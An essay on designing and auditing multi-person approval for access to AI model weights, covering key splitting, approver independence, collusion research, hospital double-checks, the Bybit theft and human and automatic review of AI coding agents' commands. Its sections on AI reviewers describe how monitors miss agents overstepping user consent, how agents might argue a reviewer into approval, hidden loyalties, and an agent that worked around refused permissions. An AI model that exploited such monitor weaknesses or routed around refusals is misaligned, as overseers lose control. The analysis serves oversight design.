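Shamir's method makes such changes easy. The dealer can draw a new line through the same secret, for example y = 5 + 7x, which gives the shares (1, 1), (2, 8) and (3, 4). An old share is then useless with a new one. Combining the old (1, 8) with the new (2, 8) gives a slope of 0 and the wrong secret, 8. But two old shares still give 5, so once a quorum of holders has left with shares from the same line, the lab needs a new key. It then has to encrypt the weights again and destroy the old encrypted copies.

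Anderson adds that when a commander dies, the deputy shouldn't end up with both halves of a key. The same applies to a manager who has one share and inherits another from an employee who quits.

Emergency overrides are harder to get right at a lab than at IANA. IANA has a deadline, because part of the internet could stop working if signatures expire, and its staff gain little by misusing the override. Few emergencies at a lab require anyone to extract the weights. If servers fail, the hardware can release the key to replacements that run an approved program, without the holders' approval. If the approved program has a dangerous flaw, the lab can shut the model down, which should never require a quorum. It would then lose some revenue until the holders approve a repaired version.

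An override should therefore allow only a few actions, such as running the previously approved program for a few more days, and should never allow anyone to export the weights. The lab should define in advance what triggers the override, as IANA learned to do in 2020, and people outside the company should receive a record of each use. IANA's policy for signing further ahead than usual requires approval from the executive management of both organizations that maintain the root. A lab can't rely on its executives for this approval if the rule is meant to restrain them.

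A lab also needs a way to recover if some key holders become permanently unreachable. It could let a smaller quorum appoint replacements after a fixed wait, perhaps 30 days, during which the remaining holders and an outside body can object. This would prevent a chief executive from exploiting the procedure quickly or in secret.

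## Choosing approvers who can afford to refuse

Splitting a key among several holders achieves little if one person can use enough shares or order the holders to use them. Two cryptocurrency services, Ronin and Multichain, failed this way in 2022 and 2023.

### Several signers, one controller

Sky Mavis created the Ronin network so that players of its game Axie Infinity could move cryptocurrency. According to Fortune (2022), any withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that approve transactions. Sky Mavis controlled four, so at least one outsider also had to sign.

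Ronin's *Back to Building*, the network's own review of the theft, describes how Sky Mavis became able to use the outsider's signature. In November 2021, Sky Mavis asked for help with heavy traffic from Axie DAO, which was linked to the game and ran another validator. Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. An attacker who broke into Sky Mavis through an employee's access could therefore produce all five signatures, and took about $625 million on March 23, 2022. According to Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M*, nobody noticed for six days, until a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't.

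Sky Mavis said it would raise the threshold to eight of nine and add more validators. A thief who controlled the same five signers would then need three more. But under an eight-of-nine rule any two signers can block a withdrawal, so Sky Mavis, which controlled four, could block every withdrawal.

Multichain, which moved cryptocurrency between networks, used threshold signatures so that no single machine held a whole key. Chinese police detained its chief executive, known as Zhaojun, in May 2023. In early July more than $100 million left the service, and a week later the rest of the team announced that it was shutting down. They said that every server holding a share of the key ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, and that nobody else could get into the servers. Zhaojun could therefore have taken the money on his own, and the staff couldn't protect it without him.

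A reviewer can check whether approvers are independent by listing, next to each one, every person or organization that could make them sign or sign in their place. The reviewer then finds the smallest number of those people or organizations that could together produce a quorum. For Ronin the number was one, because its rule required five signatures and a single company could supply them all. It is also one if a lab uses a 3-of-5 rule and the chief executive can dismiss all five approvers. Under that rule, no name should appear next to more than two approvers, so that nobody can force or block a request alone, since either takes three approvers.

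### Six questions about an approver

To fill in those names, the reviewer has to know what gives one person power over another's answer. Six questions cover most sources of that power. The cutoffs in the last column are judgment calls that a lab could set differently.

| Question | How to check | A failing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the approver? | Read the contract and the approval policy to see who can end the job or the role, on what grounds and how quickly | The chief executive can do it while a request is pending |
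| Who pays them? | Find out who sets the salary and bonus, and how long the approver could live without them | The requester's manager sets the bonus |
| What do they own? | Work out what the approver would lose if a refusal cut the company's value by 5% | More than a year's pay |
| Where does their information come from? | For the last ten requests, list the facts that reached the approver without passing through the requester | The list is empty |
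| Could they get other work? | Ask who would hire them within three months of a public refusal | Nobody in their field |
| Who chose them? | Find out who drew up the list of candidates and who would fill a vacancy | Leadership, in both cases |

Removing someone from the list of approvers is easier than firing them, and it overrules a refusal just as well. After an engineer refuses a request, a chief executive could appoint another approver the same day without changing the engineer's salary. A lab can prevent this by appointing approvers for fixed terms and delaying any removal until the approver has decided all pending requests.

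An approver who owns company stock can lose more by refusing a release than by losing a year's salary. An engineer who earns $400,000 a year and holds $10 million in stock would lose $500,000 if refusing a release cut the company's value by 5%. The lab could ask approvers to sell their shares, or it could choose people who have none. Owning shares may make someone careful about risks to the company, but it does little to make them careful about risks to everyone else.

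The question about other work also covers whether losing the job would threaten an employee's right to stay in the country. In the United States, an engineer on an H-1B work visa usually has 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor. That engineer may be a poor choice of approver even if they are the most knowledgeable person on the team.

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. A rich approver may not mind being unpopular, but their refusal has no effect if leadership can replace them by email. An approver whom nobody can dismiss will seldom see a reason to refuse if they read only the requester's summary.

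Approvers can also lose their colleagues' goodwill, which is harder to quantify. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked people to report their own performance on a task, where they could cheat for money, while a leader chose whether to check the reports. People saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, more competent and more trustworthy, and trusted them with more money in a later game. In a second experiment, this effect appeared only when the cheating also benefited the leader. An approver who works beside the people making requests faces a similar loss of trust for looking closely, especially if a successful project would benefit both. The loss is smaller for an approver from another department or organization.

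### When someone threatens both keyholders

An approver could pass all six questions and still give in to violence. In the two robberies that Pedersen uses to show the limits of two-person control, the thieves had no power over the keyholders' jobs. The insider at the Brink's-Mat warehouse, an employee who pretended to be a victim, had also given the robbers a front-door key and information about the alarm.

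The Northern Bank robbers went to the homes of the two keyholders, Chris Ward and Kevin McMullan, and got into McMullan's by posing as police officers. The gang held relatives of both men hostage while the two worked a normal shift the next day. After the bank closed at six and the other staff went home, Ward and McMullan let in the robbers, who spent two hours removing £26.5 million.

Each pair of keyholders worked at the same place, so one gang could reach both people. The root key of the internet's naming system is harder to attack this way because its outside officers live in many countries. A lab could likewise require that one of its approvers live far from the others. It could also give approvers a way to signal coercion, such as a second PIN that appears to work but alerts people elsewhere. A waiting period before the weights move would give those people time to respond. A silent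 alarm might have helped Ward and McMullan, who had a whole working day to use one, but neither knew whether his family was safe, and either might have been too afraid.

Lab leaders are much more likely to threaten someone's career or a lawsuit than to make other kinds of threats. An approver is harder to frighten with a lawsuit if their lawyer has been paid in advance from money that leadership can't withdraw.

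### Whether two people behave better than one

Approvers can also lead each other into bad decisions without any outside pressure. Economists have studied the "four-eyes principle", which requires two people to agree to a decision, using bribery games played for real money.

Schikora (2011, *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*) ran a bribery game with 192 participants in Munich. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favor, which cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from the public. Other participants bore some of this loss, and some of it reduced a donation to Doctors without Borders.

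In some groups one official decided alone. In others two officials decided together, and either could veto a deal. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had one minute to exchange messages, and after that the honest choice stood. Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official, 47% with two officials who each got as much as a lone one would have, and 42% with two who shared the money.

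If the officials had judged independently, adding one with a veto could only have reduced the success rate for a given bribe. Bribes to pairs were somewhat larger, but that explains only part of the increase, because pairs were much more likely than individuals to go along with a large bribe of the same size. Schikora concludes from the messages that arguments about profit crowded out concern for others. The same people also played together for ten rounds, which gave them time to build a profitable arrangement.

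*The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student paper with 177 participants, tested whether letting two officials talk makes them more likely to accept a bribe together. A bribe succeeded only if both accepted it, and half the groups could chat for 30 seconds first. Individual officials accepted about equally often without the chat (50%) and with it (52%). But both officials accepted 41% of bribes when they could chat, compared with 25% when they couldn't. The 25% is what one would expect from two people who each accept half the time and decide independently. After a chat, the two officials made the same choice 79% of the time, which is a correlation between 0.5 and 0.6. They also refused together more often, but that doesn't offset the extra joint acceptances, because a single refusal is enough to block a bribe. The prizes were snacks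 and drinks, so the study can't show what people would do for large sums of money.

Horten designed the study to explain why earlier experiments disagreed. In one by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, the four-eyes rule required two bribe payers to agree before making an offer, without communicating. The rule made no difference when they played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

The largest effects come from a dice game in *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015). One player rolled a die in private and reported the number to a second player, who then rolled in private and reported a number too. If the two numbers matched, each player received that many euros, and otherwise neither got anything. Honest pairs would match about 16.7% of the time, but the real pairs reported matches 81.5% of the time, and half of the second players reported a match in all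 20 rounds. People who played both parts alone reported matches 55% of the time. When the second player got a fixed euro whatever the reports, matches fell to about 41%, which suggests that an approver who gains nothing from approving will be more honest, though still far from fully honest.

Later studies have found an effect in the same direction, but often a weaker one. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (2026) mentions a replication with a smaller effect, and *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty* (Du, Ma and colleagues, 2021) found more lying in pairs even when the players sat face to face.

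*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) gives the best overall estimate, combining 123 experimental conditions with 10,923 participants. In the dice game conditions with equal payoffs, second players reported matches about 52% of the time. On a scale from 0 for honest reports to 100 for the most profitable lies, laboratory groups averaged 47 and groups in field studies averaged 13. Groups lied less when the lie hurt a third party instead of only the experimenter's budget.

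Some of the findings bear on how a lab should choose and pair approvers. Groups of three lied about as much as groups of two, so adding a third person doesn't seem to help by itself. Pairs who had followed rules in an earlier test scored 16, compared with 41 for pairs who had broken them. Partners copied each other. When the first player reported a six in the first round, the pair averaged 52, compared with 20 for other pairs. Lying also increased as the game went on.

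These results support three precautions. Approvers should record a first vote before they discuss a request, they should receive the same pay whether they approve or refuse, and the lab should change the pairings often so that two people don't settle into a habit of saying yes. The second precaution has the weakest support, since Leib and colleagues found no overall effect of whether group members' payoffs were aligned. A large limitation of the experiments is that the players profited directly from the dishonest choice, while an approver with no shares in a lab usually doesn't.

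### The staff who remain after automation

Residual staff, the people a lab still employs once AI systems do most of its research, are the obvious candidates for approvers. They know the systems and already work inside the lab's security perimeter, and employees have raised most of the objections at AI labs so far.

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, makes the case for relying on AI lab staff. It argues that they have more power than their chief executives appear to have, because so few people can do the work. One technologist told the writer that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a leading model, and standout researchers were earning $5 million a year or more. Staff had used this power to oppose military contracts, call for a government investigation of their own company, and demand new oversight bodies.

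The argument depends on scarcity, which would end if AI systems could do the same work. Forethought argues more broadly that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and that AI could remove this need, making strikes and civil disobedience ineffective. If people do 90% of a lab's work and half of them walk out, the lab loses 45% of its output. If people do only 10%, the same walkout reduces output by 5%, which leadership may hardly notice.

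Staff power may not decline smoothly. If AI does 90% of the work and only people can do the other 10%, a walkout could stop everything. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so the people who supply it may for a time have more power than before. They would lose that power quickly once AI could do the remaining tasks too, and leadership would probably know this had happened before the staff did.

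Residual staff do poorly on most of the six questions. Leadership sets their pay, can dismiss them, and chose which of them to keep. If other labs automate at the same pace, an engineer who quits may find no comparable job. Their shares may be worth more than they could earn in the rest of their careers, and would be worth the most if the company wins the race. Their biggest weakness is perhaps their information, because they would learn what thousands of AI agents are doing mainly from summaries written by other agents. Someone who had altered those agents could also control what the approvers read. An approver could guard against this by reading some of the raw logs and checking the summaries with another company's model, since one person is unlikely to have tampered with both companies' models.

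The first of two good replies is that many of these people are rich. An engineer with $20 million in the bank doesn't need another job and can refuse a request without worrying much about salary. Wealth makes it easier to lose pay or struggle to find other work, but it doesn't protect the engineer from being dismissed. It also helps less if it isn't in cash. Employees of a private company often can't sell their shares without its permission, so leadership may still have a say over most of their wealth.

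The second reply is that a formal approval role gives people power even when nobody needs them for the work. An engineer who contributes nothing to a training run can still withhold an approval that the run requires. A formal role also makes refusing part of the job, where otherwise it would look like disobedience. This seems right as long as leadership can't take the role away. A lab could let approvers keep their votes until their terms end, even if they quit or lose their jobs. Former employees would gradually lose touch with the technology, so their terms would have to end soon after they leave, perhaps within a year.

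The remaining staff also have a selfish reason to protect such a rule. Forethought points out that a leader who can replace opponents with AI could replace loyal allies too. An employee who helps remove the last check on a chief executive can't count on keeping the reward.

### How staff have fared so far

The labs' record suggests that staff can embarrass leadership and sometimes change the details of a decision, but can rarely stop one.

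An employee with valuable shares may look rich enough to object, but could lose most of that wealth by objecting if the company can take the shares back. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to give up shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, dropped the threat, and released former employees from the promise.

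Leadership can also close the team that objectors belong to. OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. It dissolved the team ten months later, after both of the team's leaders left. In October 2024 it closed a team that advised on readiness for AGI, and in February 2026 it closed its mission alignment team. None of these teams held a formal veto, but if an approval rule had named the head of one as an approver, leadership could have removed that approver by reorganizing the company. A rule should name a person with a fixed term, or an office that leadership can't abolish.

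Staff protests in 2026 had mixed results. In February, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their own leaders to refuse similar demands. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within days, then amended it after criticism from staff and the public, and its head of robotics resigned. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work, but Google signed a classified agreement. Many of the signers of these letters were hard to replace, and most had good prospects elsewhere. Residual staff would probably be easier to replace and have worse prospects.

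Staff pressure can also work in a leader's favor. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most employees threatened to quit unless he returned.

Some evidence also suggests that staff see the future differently from the public. In surveys that Anthropic published in October 2026, 91% of the employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Approvers with such similar expectations may make correlated mistakes when they judge whether a risk is worth taking. This evidence is weak, because the employees may simply be better informed, and those who answered may differ from those who didn't. Forecasts are also a poor guide to whether someone would refuse an order, because a person who expects very capable AI by 2030 could be eager to build it first or unusually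 worried about building it badly.

### Bringing in outsiders

An approver from outside the lab can be less exposed to pressure through dismissal, pay and ownership, but will usually know less and create new risks to the lab's secrets. The table compares the main candidates.

| Approver | Who could pressure them | Expertise | Risk to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab employee | Leadership | Best knowledge of the lab's own systems | Adds nobody new |
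| Trustee with no shares | Whoever appoints or reappoints trustees | Often broad rather than technical, so needs advisers | Adds a few people, who work outside the lab's security |
| Private auditor | The lab, if it chooses and pays the auditor | Good, but labs can pay the same people more | May work for several competing labs |
| Resident government evaluator | The government | Hard to recruit | The state learns the lab's plans |

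Trustees have legal power over some of a company's decisions and must use it for a stated purpose. They can be paid a salary that doesn't depend on the company's results, and hold no shares. Their main weakness is a lack of information, since a trustee who visits once a month hears mostly what the company chooses to present. A trustee who has to vote on a training run needs a small technical staff who answer to the trustees and can question the lab's engineers directly.

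Private auditors could have more expertise. Dean Ball, a policy writer who was then about to join OpenAI, proposed that the US government certify independent auditors, as it does accountants, to check each lab against its own published safety plans. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* summarizes the proposal and raises an objection from Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX. Roetzer estimates that the United States has at most about 500 top AI researchers, and asks who would audit labs instead of working in them. Ball's auditors would check plans, not approve particular acts, so an auditor with a vote would need even more skill.

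The shortage might ease if labs need fewer researchers, which is also why residual staff lose their power. More researchers would then be looking for work, and someone with ten years at a leading lab would make a very good auditor. But an auditor who still held shares in a former employer would have to sell them to pass the ownership question.

The harder problem with auditors is that a lab that chooses and pays its own can replace one who refuses too often. Researchers could similarly choose among the review boards that Kutz's investigators tested. It would be better for the trustees or a regulator to assign auditors and pay them from a fund that every lab contributes to. An audit firm should also earn only a small part of its income from any one lab.

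Government evaluators who work inside a lab, as one draft bill in Congress proposes, would not depend on the lab for their jobs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and moves them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. But government evaluators could still lose their jobs for displeasing the government. Ball notes that the administration hired someone to run its AI standards center and fired them within days. If a lab's leadership and the government want the same thing, such as a military model with fewer guardrails, a government evaluator may provide no check.

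No single kind of approver does well on every question, so a lab should mix them and then count who has power over whom. Under a 3-of-5 rule with two employees, a trustee, an auditor and a government evaluator, leadership has power over three approvers if the lab chooses and pays the auditor, and can get any request approved. If the trustee chooses the auditor instead, leadership has power over two votes, the trustee over two, including its own, and the government over one, so none of them can reach three alone.

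All three outsiders would need to see things that labs prefer to hide. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a cycle in which developers restrict access over security worries, leaving outside evaluators without the information they need. The study, written for the British defense institute RUSI, drew on 39 experts. It lists seven kinds of risk from outside access, including theft of the model, stolen login credentials, accidental exposure, and access that outlasts its purpose. Ronin's losses came from that last risk. Google supported the study, which covers private evaluators rather than regulators, so it leaves open how much a resident government evaluator should see.

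Hurel and colleagues distinguish levels of access, from asking a model questions to inspecting its weights and training data. Approvers can often manage with the lower levels. To judge a plan for a training run, an approver needs documents, test results from the starting model, and conversations with the engineers, but not the weights. An approver who suspects that a model has a hidden loyalty needs much more access, because such a model might answer ordinary questions normally. The approver could then ask a specialist to inspect the weights for a few days on the lab's own machines, under the lab's monitoring. The lab would have to agree in advance to allow this and to treat the request under review as unapproved until the specialist reports.

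## Checking that approvals are real reviews

An approver may sign without reading the request, even if nobody can dismiss them. This can happen because they have too many requests or too little time, respect the person asking, or trust the other signer. The log looks the same whether or not they reviewed the request. Hospitals have studied this problem more than most organizations, since many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient gets it.

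### Two nurses, one check

In an independent check, each nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, and the second tends to confirm it.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of whether nurses follow these rules. In one study, observers shadowed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy, which set out the steps in detail, required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses they saw. The nurses checked 36 of those doses (1%) independently, did a primed check on 92.5%, and skipped or didn't finish the check on the rest. An auditor who counted both kinds of check would have reported about 94% compliance.

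The required checks made no measurable difference. Observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without, counting any departure from the prescription or the proper procedure. When nurses could choose whether to double-check, the doses they double-checked had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the others. A check is probably more useful when someone asks for it because they are unsure.

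Independent checks were too rare in Sydney to evaluate. A trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested them with 82 nurses in simulated drug rounds containing deliberate errors. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors, and independent double checks caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' mistakes had been unrelated, pairs would have caught about 89%. The shortfall corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between their mistakes, the value that Swain and Guttmann assumed for nuclear plants.

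Part of the shortfall came from people trying less hard when they checked in pairs. Nurses with under five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they went first in a pair, and the second check brought them no significant gain. For experienced nurses, the second check raised the share of errors caught from 63.2% to 82.5%.

Zhao and colleagues list other reasons why checks lapse. Junior nurses hesitate to challenge senior ones, nurses check less when they trust the colleague who prepared the dose, and interruptions and heavy workloads also reduce checking. In one British hospital, nurses did most steps of the check more than 90% of the time but independently recalculated the dose less than a third of the time. An approver at a lab might likewise confirm the project name and budget but not consider what the model will be able to do.

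Some researchers now want hospitals to stop requiring double checks. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found only three good studies, one of which linked double checks to fewer errors. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* cites a study in which mandatory checks for high-risk medicines were dropped and errors did not rise over 40 months and 4,417 children. But all this research concerns honest mistakes. A second signature also forces a dishonest person to deceive or recruit someone, which helps even when the check is fairly careless.

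### How people approve AI agents' requests

AI coding agents can ask for approval hundreds of times in a session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, traditionally asked users before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't reviewing the commands, because most commands are harmless.

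Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The test may understate how well employees would guard their own lab, because the testers had no real systems to protect and Anthropic was making the case for automatic review. But if each approver missed 86% of bad requests, nearly half would still get past five approvers deciding independently.

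People did better in an experiment in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). An AI assistant took 18 actions in a simulated day, and 7 of them went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions, spending about eight seconds on each decision. They readily approved actions that seemed helpful. For instance, 88% let the assistant phone the airport, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were traveling.

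Yan's participants worked in a short session with plain-language descriptions, and more than a third of the requests they saw were bad. A lab's approvers may go months without seeing a bad request, which is closer to the conditions in Anthropic's test.

Yan also let 35 people set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Their overall block rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked about every action, but they felt about as much in control. If a lab knows it never wants an action to happen, it should forbid it rather than leave it to approvers. It also shouldn't treat approvers' confidence as evidence that the rule works.

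The content of a request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically showing a command without its effect. Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject more when they can tell what they are agreeing to. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) offers this as a hypothesis for future research, predicting that previews of an action's effects lead to better decisions.

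### Three signers and one false screen

Reading a request carefully doesn't help an approver if the screen displays it incorrectly. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept funds in an offline wallet that needed at least three signers to approve a transfer, according to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The signers used a web page run by a separate company, Safe.

Attackers got into a Safe developer's computer, as The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports, and changed the code behind that page. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reports that public web archives hold both the original and the altered code from February 19, 2025. The new code affected only Bybit's wallets, so Safe's other customers had nothing to notice.

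Two days later, Bybit's staff went to approve a routine transfer. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, which attributes the theft to North Korean operatives, the page showed what looked like a legitimate transaction to the intended destination. The staff's signatures instead approved a request that gave the attackers control of the wallet. They took about $1.5 billion. Early forensic work found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems.

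Bybit had enough signers, and nothing suggests that any of them was dishonest or under pressure. But they all relied on the same web page, so one false description misled them all. Adding more signers who relied on that page would not have helped.

Hacken's *Bybit Hack* argues that signing devices should clearly display what someone is signing. An organization could go further and have one signer decode each transaction on a different machine, with software from another supplier. That signer would check the data being signed without relying on the page's description of it.

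### When AI writes both the request and the summary

Approvers at a lab can be misled as Bybit's were, even without an attacker. Suppose an engineer who wants to fine-tune a model has AI agents prepare the request. One agent writes it, another runs tests and writes the supporting analysis, and a third summarizes both on one page for the approvers. All three are copies of the same model. If that model misunderstands what the new training data will do, the same mistake can appear in all three documents, and two approvers who read only the summary will share it.

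Approvers need some facts that don't pass through the requester's agents. For a training run, the approval system could read the job's settings directly from the job scheduler. The approval should apply to a fingerprint of those settings, so a job with different settings won't start. Approvers should also be able to open the raw test results, rerun a test of their choice and question the engineer in person.

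AI reviewers need the same access to original material. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example in which an assistant made an error while answering a question from three retrieved passages. A second model missed the error when it saw only the answer, but flagged it when it could also read the passages.

Extra material from the requester can make a review worse. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic withheld the explanations so that an agent couldn't argue the reviewer into a bad decision. The reviewer also did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions when it saw both the explanations and the tool output. Without them, though, the reviewer sometimes can't tell where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job it wants to delete.

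A lab could first give its approvers the original instruction, the exact action proposed and the underlying data, and show them the requester's argument only after they have written down a provisional view, so that the argument doesn't shape their first judgment.

### AI advice to approvers

An AI adviser has the advantage of not getting tired. In Anthropic's test, the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, no matter how long the session had lasted. Human testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. A tired person adds almost nothing to a good automatic check when the dangers are obvious and come in a long stream of requests.

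The reviewer did worse on ambiguous cases. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real incidents in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the PR's history. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure, so AI is better used to screen the many small requests and to look for problems in the few large ones that people decide.

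Advice from the model that made the request is not independent, even if it comes from another copy. Both copies have the same weights, so they are likely to have the same blind spots, and if someone trained a hidden loyalty into the model, both have it. A different model from the same lab is a modest improvement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes are more alike when the models come from the same developer or share a base architecture, and that more accurate models also make more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as capabilities rise. Both papers tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, but their results suggest that even a competitor's model is only partly independent.

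A lab that doesn't want to send its plans to a competitor could instead run another developer's published model on its own machines. The model would be a weaker adviser but a more independent one. Someone other than the requester should control its instructions, and its report should go straight to the approvers.

The adviser should also see earlier refusals. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described refusing several permission requests, after which the agent continued another way.

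### What an auditor can measure

An audit starts with a log that neither requesters nor approvers can edit. It should record who made each request and for whom, the fingerprint of the approved action, what each approver opened, and when and why they made their decision. The auditor then collects, directly from the machines, a separate list of what happened, such as every training job that started and every time someone read the weights. Any action on that list without a matching approval bypassed the rule.

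The time an approver spends on a request is easy to measure but is weak evidence of a real review. A 6,000-word request takes about 25 minutes to read, so an approver who signed after 90 seconds didn't read it. A long review time proves much less, since someone can leave a page open while doing other work. The second nurses in Sydney spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, and the required checks still had no detectable effect.

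Refusal rates are also hard to interpret. An approver who would refuse 1% of requests still has a 13% chance of refusing none of 200. Staff may also withdraw or fix a doubtful request after an informal conversation, so a real review can happen without a refusal. The auditor should also count withdrawn and amended requests, and check whether refusals disappear when the requester is senior. Setting a target refusal rate would be a mistake, because approvers could meet it by refusing trivial requests.

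The most direct test is to plant bad requests and count how many get approved. If approvers refuse all 30 planted requests, their miss rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level, because approvers with that miss rate would refuse all 30 about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). When approvers miss none, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of planted requests.

| Planted requests | 95% upper bound if approvers refuse all | 95% upper bound if they approve one |
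|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

A lab that handles 20 requests a week could add 30 planted requests over six months and increase the workload by only about 6%. Showing that approvers miss fewer than 1% of planted requests would take 300 of them, far too many for a short list of serious decisions.

If each approver records a decision before seeing the other's, the same tests also measure how independent the approvers are. Suppose two approvers each miss 6 of 60 planted requests. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss the same request less than once on average. If they miss four of the same requests, the correlation between their mistakes is about 0.6, and the second approver adds much less protection than the rule's designer assumed.

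The bound applies only to the kind of request that the auditor planted. Approvers who reject thirty crude fakes from junior engineers may still approve a bad request that is well disguised or comes from the chief executive. Someone outside the approvers' team should write the planted requests, base them on real ones and send some in the names of senior people who have agreed to this. As in Anthropic's test, approving a planted request must not trigger any action. Approvers should refuse a bad request even if they suspect a test, and nobody should be able to get one approved by saying that it is only a test.

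### How the NSA's controls looked on inspection

The experience of the US National Security Agency (NSA) shows how much an outside inspection can find. Between August 2012 and May 2013, a contractor in Hawaii, Edward Snowden, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. In June 2013 the agency began 40 "Secure-the-Net" initiatives to keep insiders from doing this again. One required two people for access to data centers and machine rooms. The director wanted all 40 finished by June 2015, and that month the agency told Congress it had completed 34 of them.

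Congress also ordered an independent check, which led to the DoD Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The report was secret until a redacted version came out in June 2017 in response to a Freedom of Information request, according to Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found* (2017). The auditors chose seven initiatives that they considered higher risk, so their results can't be extended to all 40. They visited four sites, interviewed staff, read policies and access logs, and tried to get into server racks.

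| Initiative | What the auditors concluded |
|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Done |
| Count the system administrators | Done |
| Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly done, and not extended to all high-risk users |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effectively done |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effectively done |
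| Fewer staff allowed to move data on removable media | Not effectively done |

The DoD Inspector General found that staff followed consistent procedures for authorizing entry to the rooms. But at three of the four sites, auditors found unlocked server racks and sensitive equipment inside the rooms. The agency also lacked guidance on managing keys. Even if the two-person rule made two people enter a room together, one of them could then reach the machines without opening another lock.

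The NSA recorded its cut in privileged users as complete in July 2013, a month after the leak. Auditors repeatedly asked how many privileged users there were before and after the cut, but officials couldn't tell them. The agency had kept the original list in a manual spreadsheet, which it no longer had. It had asked some users to reapply for access, then treated the new baseline as a reduction. The number of privileged users rose steadily afterwards. The agency did something similar with the staff who could move data. Officials admitted that they had written some of the internal reports on completed initiatives after declaring those initiatives complete.

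The agency replied that it had acted urgently after a serious leak and that no plan could remove every insider risk. The inspector general accepted both points but kept the findings, arguing that the agency needed a way to measure progress before it started. A lab should likewise record how many people can access its weights, and how many exemptions exist, before it announces a new approval rule. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether either number fell.

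### Who could audit a lab

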